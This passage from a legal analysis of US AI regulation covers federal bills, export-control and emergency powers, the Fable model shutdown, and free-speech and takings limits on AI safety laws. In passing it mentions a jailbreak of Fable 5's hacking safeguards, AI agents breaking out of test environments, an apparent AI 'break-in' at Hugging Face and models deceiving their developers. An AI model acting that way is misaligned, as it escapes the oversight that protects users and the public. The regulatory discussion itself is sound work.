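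ARI proposes that the government set standards for weapons, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. The regulator could change technical requirements but never lower the margin of safety. This limit would stop developers from weakening their promises, but it might also preserve an early mistake.

**Audit.** ARI points out that there is not yet a healthy market in AI auditors. Once the market matures, ARI would let private firms check whether a developer follows its own framework, but only the government would judge whether the framework is good enough. Experience in aviation supports that caution. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress tightened the rules for delegating certification in 2020.

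The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors from the start. It requires them to be independent of the AI industry and lets the regulator revoke their licences, but the developer chooses and pays them. Using government examiners instead would require more money and staff. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Trahan said the June draft would raise the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models, from $15 million to $100 million.

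A daily fine matters even to a rich company because it accumulates. Under either congressional text, a violation that lasted 30 days could cost a developer $30 million. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, which would close a gap in California's SB 53. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have to be reported under this rule.

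The June draft would have preempted state laws on how companies build models, even where Congress had set no rule of its own. Trahan's office told Saxena that these would include a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. Trahan defended a single federal standard for development, arguing that states would keep control of deployment and that the expiry date would force Congress to revisit the law.

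Her line would have had an odd effect on the example statute. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, so it would have displaced many of the disclosure and audit duties a state imposes. The state could have argued that its licence survived because a licence controls the release itself. The developer would have answered that the tests required for the licence take place before release.

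The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower. Trahan's office describes it as barring "new substantive obligations" on developers, but also as aimed at the laws already passed in California, New York and Illinois. The final text should make clear whether "new" protects existing laws. ARI's approach would leave the three state laws in force but let a developer satisfy an equivalent state duty by complying with the federal one.

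Trahan has since moved towards ARI's position. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she is rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1. He had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The bill faces the same January 3 deadline as Warner's.

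Neither congressional text includes the example statute's licence or service duty. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register, but the filing, like the one in the engrossed Illinois bill, contains no information about whether a model is safe. In that respect, both congressional texts require much less of developers than the Jayapal charter would.

### Reporting orders and emergency powers

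In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because no statute allowed the seizure and Congress had declined to grant that power five years earlier. A president who wants to bind AI developers without a new law must likewise find authority in an existing statute.

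President Joe Biden based reporting requirements for AI developers on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information about the industries that support national defence. His executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The companies had to describe their training plans, security for model weights and safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule became final.

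A future president could restore the reporting duty while the act remains in force, but most of the act will expire unless Congress renews it. The act also lets the government require a company to fill defence orders before other customers' orders. These powers support a confidential version of the disclosure duty and a duty to serve one customer, the government. The act does not create a general safety standard for private products or require a licence to release them.

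The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad to block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to stop a developer from selling access to a hostile government, but not to audit a model that an American company sells to Americans. The act also excludes "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal courts blocked orders against the video app TikTok partly for that reason. A developer would argue that a model's answers are information too. The Supreme Court did uphold a law aimed at TikTok that Congress passed in 2024.

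The Court read the emergency act narrowly again in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding that the power to "regulate" imports did not include the power to tax them. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the rule from *West Virginia*. The Court would be sceptical of a president who claimed that the same word let him license AI models.

### Voluntary reviews and the Fable shutdown

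Trump's order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An early draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later one would have allowed 90 days. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Five developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, and OpenAI called on Congress to make such tests mandatory.

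A developer that refuses to take part breaks no law. But the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section on model reviews, and another clause in the Federal Register text preserves agencies' existing authority. The Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

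Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the order, a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Treating access to a model as an export was new, and no court has ruled on it. A challenge would be difficult because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual rules on public comment and judicial review.

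Export law lets the government control which foreigners use a model. It gives no direct authority over a release limited to Americans, but the shutdown showed that an order about foreigners can take a product away from everyone. The shutdown also gave the government leverage. Access to Fable returned on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with the government on future models. Those terms look like a safety standard, but the parties negotiated them in private, and the next developer cannot learn from them what it must do. On June 26, at the government's request, another company released its new models to a small group first. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of export controls, which seems fair.

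The FRONTIER Act would replace this with a public procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. No federal official could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. Commerce might still say it was controlling foreign access, so the bill should state whether this limit covers export orders. ARI would allow only 72 hours before the government had to go to court.

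### The accord and the Anthropic designation

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers more safety measures than the June order but has less force. Its six signatories committed to internal controls on their models, a separate team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government cannot compel anything under it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The text does concede that it may make sense to turn the measures into law, and a legislature could quote that concession in its findings.

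The government has more leverage as a customer. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Tom's Hardware reports that the designation bars defence contractors from using the company's technology.

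In August a federal court in California found that a designation of Anthropic under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on October 13. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

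The appeals ruling lets the government refuse to buy from a developer and keep its products out of defence work, but not order changes to a model, stop sales to ordinary customers or require an audit. Relying on it could even harm safety. Every developer can influence its own models, and it needs that ability to repair a dangerous one. If the government can treat that ability as a security risk, a developer that depends on defence contracts has a reason to promise fewer safeguards.

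## Writing safety duties that survive a free-speech challenge

A developer that sues over a safety law will probably lead with the First Amendment, because it requires the state to prove its justification for restricting speech, while a court can assume a justification under due process. The Supreme Court's advertising cases show how this difference arose. The Oklahoma law in *Lee Optical* also banned advertising for eyeglass frames, and in 1955 the Court upheld that ban as ordinary business regulation. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), it struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. Virginia could have set those prices under *Nebbia*, but it could not stop pharmacists from advertising them.

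In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records for marketing. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, warned of a return to *Lochner*. Justice Anthony Kennedy replied that the Constitution enacts no economic theory but does enact the First Amendment. As Breyer recognized, a company that would lose under rational-basis review has an incentive to persuade the court that the rule concerns information, because the rule then faces a much stricter test. AI developers can make this argument because they sell little besides information.

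### Code, training and answers

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but federal export rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for him two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no adequate route to a court.

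*Bernstein* is a weak precedent for the idea that code is speech, although people often cite it. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing took place. Another appeals court did protect source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), and that ruling stands. But both courts were thinking of code that programmers read, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a reader.

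Developers have a better argument about training, based on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited how large social media companies could remove, rank or label posts. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices on this point, treated selecting and arranging other people's posts as expression, and said a state may not interfere with it to produce a better balance of views. A developer also selects the text it trains a model on, and then rewards some answers over others, often to match a written account of how it wants the model to behave. A law requiring developers to make their models more or less conservative would probably fail under *Moody*.

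Most safety duties don't affect expressive choices, though. Leaving a test network connected to the internet, for example, doesn't express an opinion. Justice Kagan also did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online. Justice Barrett, who joined her opinion, asked in a separate concurrence whether a person with First Amendment rights makes any expressive choice when a company leaves the decisions to an AI.

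Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but she also let product liability claims continue so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

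Conway's doubt is unlikely to become a general rule. It would be strange if a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor merely because no human wrote the criticism, and users' right to receive information would probably prevent that. But protecting a model's answers would not settle whether a state may inspect the developer's security. Conway's distinction between design and ideas is more useful to a legislature than deciding whether "AI is speech".

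### The tests for compelled disclosure

The disclosure duty affects speech more directly than the example statute's other duties. Courts may apply any of the tests below, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) set out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

| Test | Typical trigger | What the law needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | A purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure in commercial speech | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |
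| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | Other regulation of commercial speech | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, going no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring |

The two easier tests come from cases about advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Court struck down New York's ban on an electricity company's advertising to promote electricity use. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees. The Court let Ohio discipline him for not disclosing that those clients might still owe court costs.

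Judges disagree about how far these cases reach. The Supreme Court has often described commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, while the Ninth Circuit also counts some factual information about products on the market. Some judges would apply *Zauderer* only to rules that correct misleading advertisements, a view Sokhansanj and Arnold call a minority position. *Moody* gives some support to the broader view, because Kagan cited *Zauderer* as the test for rules that made platforms explain why they had removed a post, even though those rules were not aimed at misleading advertising.

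*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the easier tests less dependable. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose in their advertisements that they had no licence. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against both requirements. The licensed centres' notice did not qualify for *Zauderer* because it concerned the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The unlicensed centres' disclosure failed even under *Zauderer* because California had shown only a hypothetical risk of confusion, and because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. The majority said it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings.

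In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how their rules treated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the panel suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies. But California had chosen a list of politically fraught subjects and required a report on each, so the panel applied strict scrutiny. California gave up those sections in a settlement the next year.

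*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, is the more difficult precedent for AI safety rules. California had required online businesses to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The reports were confidential, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies give opinions about what content might harm a child. So a state cannot avoid strict scrutiny just by having developers send their risk assessments to an official instead of publishing them.

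Scientific disagreement did not weaken the state's case in *Jacobson*, but it can defeat a compelled warning. When California required a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, the Ninth Circuit counted the scientific dispute against the state because the dispute made the warning controversial. Experts also disagree sharply about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A state may regulate developers' conduct based on the more worried view, but it will have trouble making developers state that view as their own.

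### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The law lists twelve topics, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* sets out. They include:

- who supplied or owns the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
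- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
- whether the developer cleaned the data or added synthetic data.

The act does not require developers to disclose their datasets or model weights. It has no penalty clause, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing.

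xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and asked a federal court to suspend the law's application to it while the case continued. It argued that California was compelling it to speak and was trying to influence what its models say by exposing the data behind them. It also made claims about vagueness and its property in trade secrets. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026.

Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A hospital might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI pointed to a passage in the legislative record about data "riddled with" bias, but the words came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and the act did not require developers to disclose anything about bias. A legislature should expect opponents to search supporters' statements for such passages.

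He said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under the stricter test, he found it hard to believe that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. But he thought the evidence might eventually show that they were of limited use or that California had asked for too much. California won for now, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

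xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed. It wants strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters want something close to rational basis, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, which reports fears that a broad ruling could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A group of 28 scholars and organisations compared the summaries to ingredient labels. They pointed out that xAI had already complied without apparent harm to its business, as the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) records.

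A Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosures, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

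### Drug prices and emissions

The drug-price ruling concerned a 2018 Oregon law. If a drug costs at least $100 for a month's supply and its price has risen by 10 percent or more in a year, the manufacturer must report its costs, revenue and profit to a state agency, which normally posts the information online. The manufacturer must also explain in a narrative why it raised the price. A district judge held that the reporting requirement violated the First Amendment. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reversed 2–1 in an opinion by Judge Lucy Koh.

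Koh distinguished having to tell the government something from having to tell the public. Companies already report chemical use, medical device failures and executive pay to federal agencies, which often publish what they receive. She saw "compelling reasons" not to presume that such requirements need strict scrutiny unless they demand a political or ideological statement. But she held more narrowly that the reports were commercial speech, because they contained economic information about particular drugs on the market, and that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the duty to explain pricing strategy but accepted the duties to report plain facts such as a drug's price and sales revenue.

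Another panel divided over two California climate laws on November 9, 2026. SB 253 requires companies with revenues above $1 billion to report greenhouse gas emissions. The court let California demand figures for a company's own emissions and for the energy it buys, treating them as commercial speech that could help investors. It ruled against requiring figures for suppliers' and customers' emissions, because they concerned other people's conduct and often relied on estimates. SB 261 required a report every two years on the financial risks climate change posed to the company. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court applied strict scrutiny to this law too, because it demanded predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

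California had also argued that its emissions rules would prevent misleading environmental advertising. The court rejected that purpose because the record did not show that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled people. Under the standard Justice Douglas applied in *Lee Optical*, the court could have assumed that they might, without requiring evidence.

The climate ruling partly addresses xAI's main complaint about the Oregon decision. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, argued that Koh's approach had no limit, so a state could make Rolex explain how it chooses its customers or Goldman Sachs disclose its junior bankers' hours. The Ninth Circuit has now found some limits, for forecasts and for facts about other companies. But Judge Bennett, dissenting in part, would have blocked SB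 253 entirely. He thought that information about a company does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

The Supreme Court may change this. In June 2026 it asked the federal government whether it should hear the Oregon case. The Court makes that request in only about a dozen cases a term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (Morgan, 2026), an article from a group that wants the law struck down. One question in the petition is whether the aim of correcting "information asymmetries" about a product is enough to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. If the Court rules that it is not, AB 2013 will need a better justification than helping consumers make informed choices.

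xAI's own brief helps the case for a safety law. In it, xAI argues that *Zauderer* applies only to misleading advertising, but concedes in a footnote that health and safety warnings may also qualify because of their long history.

### Asking for facts instead of forecasts

Suppose the disclosure duty told each developer to "assess the catastrophic risks its models pose to society". A developer would compare that to SB 261, since it calls for a prediction and a view about what society should fear. A legislature could obtain most of the same information by requiring the developer to publish:

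- the tests it ran on a particular model for help with biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, with the results;
- the security and containment measures it currently uses;
- its existing rule for delaying or withdrawing a model, if it has one.

A developer could lawfully answer that it ran no such tests. It could also comply while insisting that talk of catastrophe is nonsense, and readers could draw their own conclusions.

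Tying the duty to a particular model that customers can use also strengthens the claim that the disclosure is commercial speech. Because most of the people a catastrophe might kill are not customers, the state should explain how buyers would use the information. For example, a bank that builds its software on a model has good reason to ask whether the model's agents have ever broken out of a test environment. The court accepted investors' interest in emissions figures, and investors may want the same information about agents as the bank does.

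Incident reports are the part of the duty most likely to survive a free-speech challenge, as long as they are triggered by an event rather than an opinion. SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers requires a judgment about risk. A requirement to report when a model enters a computer system without permission depends on a fact, so it is easier to defend in court, and it would also cover the Hugging Face break-in.

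Requiring some forecasts may be worth the legal risk, because a list of past tests doesn't show what a developer expects from its next model. A state could distinguish such a requirement from SB 261 because it would concern dangers from the company's own product, and the statute could define those dangers by deaths and dollar losses, leaving less room for ideology. The court that considered SB 261 also thought California could have encouraged voluntary climate reports instead, but the state's legislature has already found that AI developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent.

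The court also said California could simply have regulated emissions. Disclosure is therefore an odd choice for a cautious legislature, because a duty to keep dangerous models off the open internet might face an easier constitutional test than a duty to write about the danger. The groups supporting AB 2013 call disclosure the lightest form of AI regulation, and it is the lightest in cost. A state that wants only the report should explain why, perhaps because it does not yet know which containment rules work.

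Facts and forecasts should go in separate sections, with a clause saying that each section stays in force if a court strikes down the other. In the Oregon case, the district judge struck down the entire reporting requirement after hearing arguments about a single paragraph of it. California's valid emissions rules are at similar risk, because a lower court must now decide whether they can survive without the part about suppliers and customers.

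### When an audit or licence becomes censorship

The audit duty mainly regulates conduct, since the developer has to open its records and systems to an examiner. It raises a speech issue if the developer must also publish the result, as Illinois requires. A statute would be safer if it had the auditor file the report with the state and the state publish it. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made fundraisers tell donors what share of past gifts had reached charities, but said the state could publish the fundraisers' financial filings itself.

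The grounds for failing an audit also matter. Checking whether agents can escape a test environment is inspecting a safeguard, but if the statute lets the auditor fail a model for giving biased or misleading answers about politics, the audit becomes a way to control opinions.

A licence carries more risk because it can amount to a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts distrust prior restraints even when the subject is frightening. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. A state that required a licence to publish a research paper about a model would face the same distrust.

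Releasing a model is different from publishing a paper about it, but some forms of release are closer to publishing than others. A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download has the best analogy to Bernstein, especially if it also posts readable code and documentation. A company that sells access to an agent running on its own computers looks more like the operator of a machine. The licence duty should therefore control the working system and exempt papers, documentation and test results.

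The grounds for refusing a licence matter even more. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine's website had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was partly speech but, applying intermediate scrutiny, upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the program did when run, regardless of any information it conveyed to programmers. By the same reasoning, a state could refuse a licence because an AI agent can break into hospital computers unaided.

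Weapons advice is harder to classify. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen is dangerous because of the content of its answer, so a developer could call a safety rule covering such answers content-based. Calling it a rule about "capability" would not settle the question. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s “Captive Audience” Meeting Ban on Hold* reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in 2026. California claimed that its law protecting workers who skipped their employers' political meetings regulated only conduct, but the court disagreed because the law applied only when the employer communicated its views.

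The state might win anyway. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups regulated speech because of its content, applied a demanding test and upheld the ban six to three. The advice there was about resolving disputes peacefully, and a pathogen recipe is far more dangerous. But *Holder* concerned advice given in coordination with known terrorist groups, whereas most of a model's users are strangers with innocent questions. The state would need evidence that the model gives substantially more help than a library or a search engine, and a threshold based on that added help. A refusal on the ground that a model "could spread dangerous ideas" would almost certainly fail.

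A court can strike down a licensing law for its procedure even when the grounds for the law are sound. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act quickly, go to court themselves and carry the burden of proof. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), content-neutral permit schemes need fewer safeguards, but they still need definite standards and judicial review. Since nobody knows which case would govern an AI licence, a careful legislature would assume *Freedman* applies. It would list the capabilities that justify refusal, set a short deadline for decisions and make the regulator ask a judge for any extension.

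### What the common-carrier label changes

A legislature might hope to avoid these difficulties by declaring developers to be common carriers. Texas tried this with the largest social media platforms, in a law that barred them from removing posts because of their viewpoint. In its findings, the legislature called the platforms common carriers and, in the phrase from *Munn*, "affected with a public interest".

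The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the law in *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2022). Judge Andrew Oldham held that removing posts was censorship, not speech. He also argued that a state may forbid discrimination by communications companies that offer their service to everyone on the same terms, as states had done with telegraph companies.

The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in *Moody*, along with one against Florida's law, because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. Kagan also explained why the Fifth Circuit was wrong about the platforms' main feeds. She did not set a rule about common carriers, and some of her colleagues wanted to leave the question open. But Texas's statute called the platforms common carriers, and five justices still treated the feeds as protected expression.

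Older cases also suggest that calling a company a public utility does little to weaken its free-speech rights. Central Hudson, a regulated utility with a monopoly over electricity in its area, won its free-speech case. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make another utility, Pacific Gas & Electric, enclose a consumer group's newsletter with its bills. A telephone company must carry its customers' calls because the words are the customers', but being a carrier doesn't stop the company from having its own opinions. An AI model composes its answers, and Judge King treated Google's search results as Google's own for much the same reason.

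The service duty could still survive if it controlled only price and access. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court said that ordinary price regulation affects speech only incidentally, but held that New York's rule about how shops described credit card surcharges regulated speech. A cap on the price of a model's answers would be ordinary price regulation.

A developer challenging a duty to provide access would cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. The decision relied on the fact that the designer and the state had agreed that each site would be her own original, customised expression. A developer sells access on standard terms and never sees most of the answers, so an order to sell the same model to two rival hospitals would probably stand. An order that the model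 write equally persuasive speeches for both candidates for governor would raise the same problem as the Texas law in *Moody*.

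## Property claims: takings, trade secrets and fair returns

A developer may argue that the state owes it compensation for a costly safety law, even one that satisfies the First Amendment. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property if it pays compensation, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that rule to the states. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts should generally not block a government's action as a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. A developer that wins may therefore receive money while the safety rule stays in force, although a state that owed billions would probably repeal the rule.

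The government nearly always has to pay when it seizes land or goods, but usually doesn't when it only regulates them. Courts use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Penn Central Transp. Co. v. New York City* (1978) to identify most of the regulations that do require payment.

### A delayed or refused release

Penn Central, a railroad company, owned Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark. New York City refused to let it build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top, and the company claimed that the city had taken its airspace. Justice William Brennan, writing for a 6–3 majority, conceded that the Court had never found a "set formula" for such cases. He named the factors that mattered most:

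- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the rule interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations";
- the character of the government's action, since a physical invasion looks more like a taking than a programme that spreads benefits and burdens across society.

Brennan considered the whole site instead of treating the airspace as a separate piece of property. The company could keep running a station there, as it had for more than half a century, and it accepted that it could earn a reasonable return from the site. It could also transfer its unused building rights to other sites nearby.

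He also listed owners who had lost far more and received nothing. One was Mugler, the Kansas brewer. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made landowners cut down ornamental cedars because the trees carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards. In *Goldblatt v. Hempstead* (1962), a town's safety ordinance effectively closed a sand and gravel pit that had operated since 1927. The main case on the other side was *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922). A coal company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine beneath it, and the state then banned mining that made houses sink. The Court found a taking because the ban made mining the coal commercially impracticable.

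If a regulator takes four months to license a model that cost $2 billion to train, the developer loses sales and rivals may catch up. But the developer can keep selling its older models, and if the licence controls only release within the state, it can sell the new one elsewhere. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A four-month licensing delay would almost certainly not be a taking.

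The developer has a better argument after an outright refusal, because it can say that the refusal destroyed the whole value of its property, the model. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a rule that leaves land with no economic use is generally a taking, and the court doesn't weigh Brennan's factors. The state would reply that the court should consider the developer's whole business, as Brennan considered the whole site. The Supreme Court has not decided how to define the relevant property for a trained model.

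The developer would probably lose even if a court treated the model separately. *Lucas* warned owners of personal property that new regulation might make their property worthless, because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely. The Ninth Circuit quoted that warning in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Oregon drug-price case, and doubted that the total-loss rule applies to anything but land. A model that was refused approval would usually keep some value anyway, because the developer could use it internally, if the law allowed that, or improve its safeguards and apply again.

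A developer's expectations depend partly on when it invested. A company that begins a training run after the licence law takes effect knows that the state may refuse it a licence. One that finished its run a month before the law took effect has a stronger claim, though Mugler lost in much the same position. A legislature could reduce the risk of a successful claim by letting models already on sale stay on sale while the regulator reviews them, unless the regulator finds an urgent danger.

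The developer's claim would be much stronger if the state acquired the model for its own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court found a taking where the federal government had ordered raisin growers to hand over 47 percent of a year's crop in exchange for permission to sell the rest. A regulator that needs a copy of a model's weights for testing should delete it when testing ends and keep other agencies from using it, so that the arrangement resembles an inspection more than the raisin programme.

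### Pesticide data and cigarette recipes

Information can be property too. A trade secret is information that a company keeps confidential and that gives it an advantage because competitors don't have it. Publication ends the secrecy, so a duty to publish can destroy the information's value to the company even if the state acquires nothing.

The Supreme Court has decided only once whether disclosing trade secrets can be a taking, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Federal law required companies to register pesticides before selling them, and Monsanto had submitted formulas and safety data with its applications. Congress changed the confidentiality rules twice, so the outcome depended on when Monsanto submitted each piece of data.

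| Date of submission | What the pesticide law provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | No publication of data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | Publication of health, safety and environmental data allowed | No |

Monsanto had a protected expectation of secrecy only while the statute guaranteed it. Before 1972 there was no guarantee, and a company in an industry of such public concern had to expect that the government might publish its data. After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms when it applied. The Court said a company that found those terms unacceptable could choose to sell its pesticides only abroad. The 1978 amendments still protected some secrets, such as manufacturing processes.

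A state AI law could accidentally recreate the takings problem from Monsanto's middle period, when the law promised to keep trade secrets confidential. If a developer files a confidential risk summary with California's Office of Emergency Services and the legislature later decides to publish all the old summaries, the developer could base a takings claim on the confidentiality promise in force when it filed. The state could avoid most of the problem by publishing only future filings.

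Companies have had more success where a state gave them little in return for their secrets. In 1996 Massachusetts ordered tobacco companies to list almost every additive in each brand, in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for New England ruled against the law. In the lead opinion, Judge Juan Torruella distinguished Monsanto's registration from the right to sell a lawful product, which he did not consider a benefit the state could trade for a company's secrets. The companies had spent heavily to protect their recipes, and the law required them to disclose additives whether or not anyone thought them harmful.

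The Ninth Circuit was much less receptive to that kind of argument in *Stolfi*. Oregon lets drug manufacturers mark parts of their price reports as trade secrets, but a state agency may publish the marked parts if the public interest requires it. Although the agency had never published any of the thousands of items marked, manufacturers sued, claiming that every use of this public-interest exception would be a taking. A district judge agreed because he thought the state gave them nothing in return.

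The Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that manufacturers received access to a highly regulated market, as Monsanto had, and could keep their secrets by selling elsewhere. It also thought that publishing part of a compilation might leave the rest valuable. But it rejected only the claim that every disclosure would be a taking, so a manufacturer could still sue over a particular disclosure.

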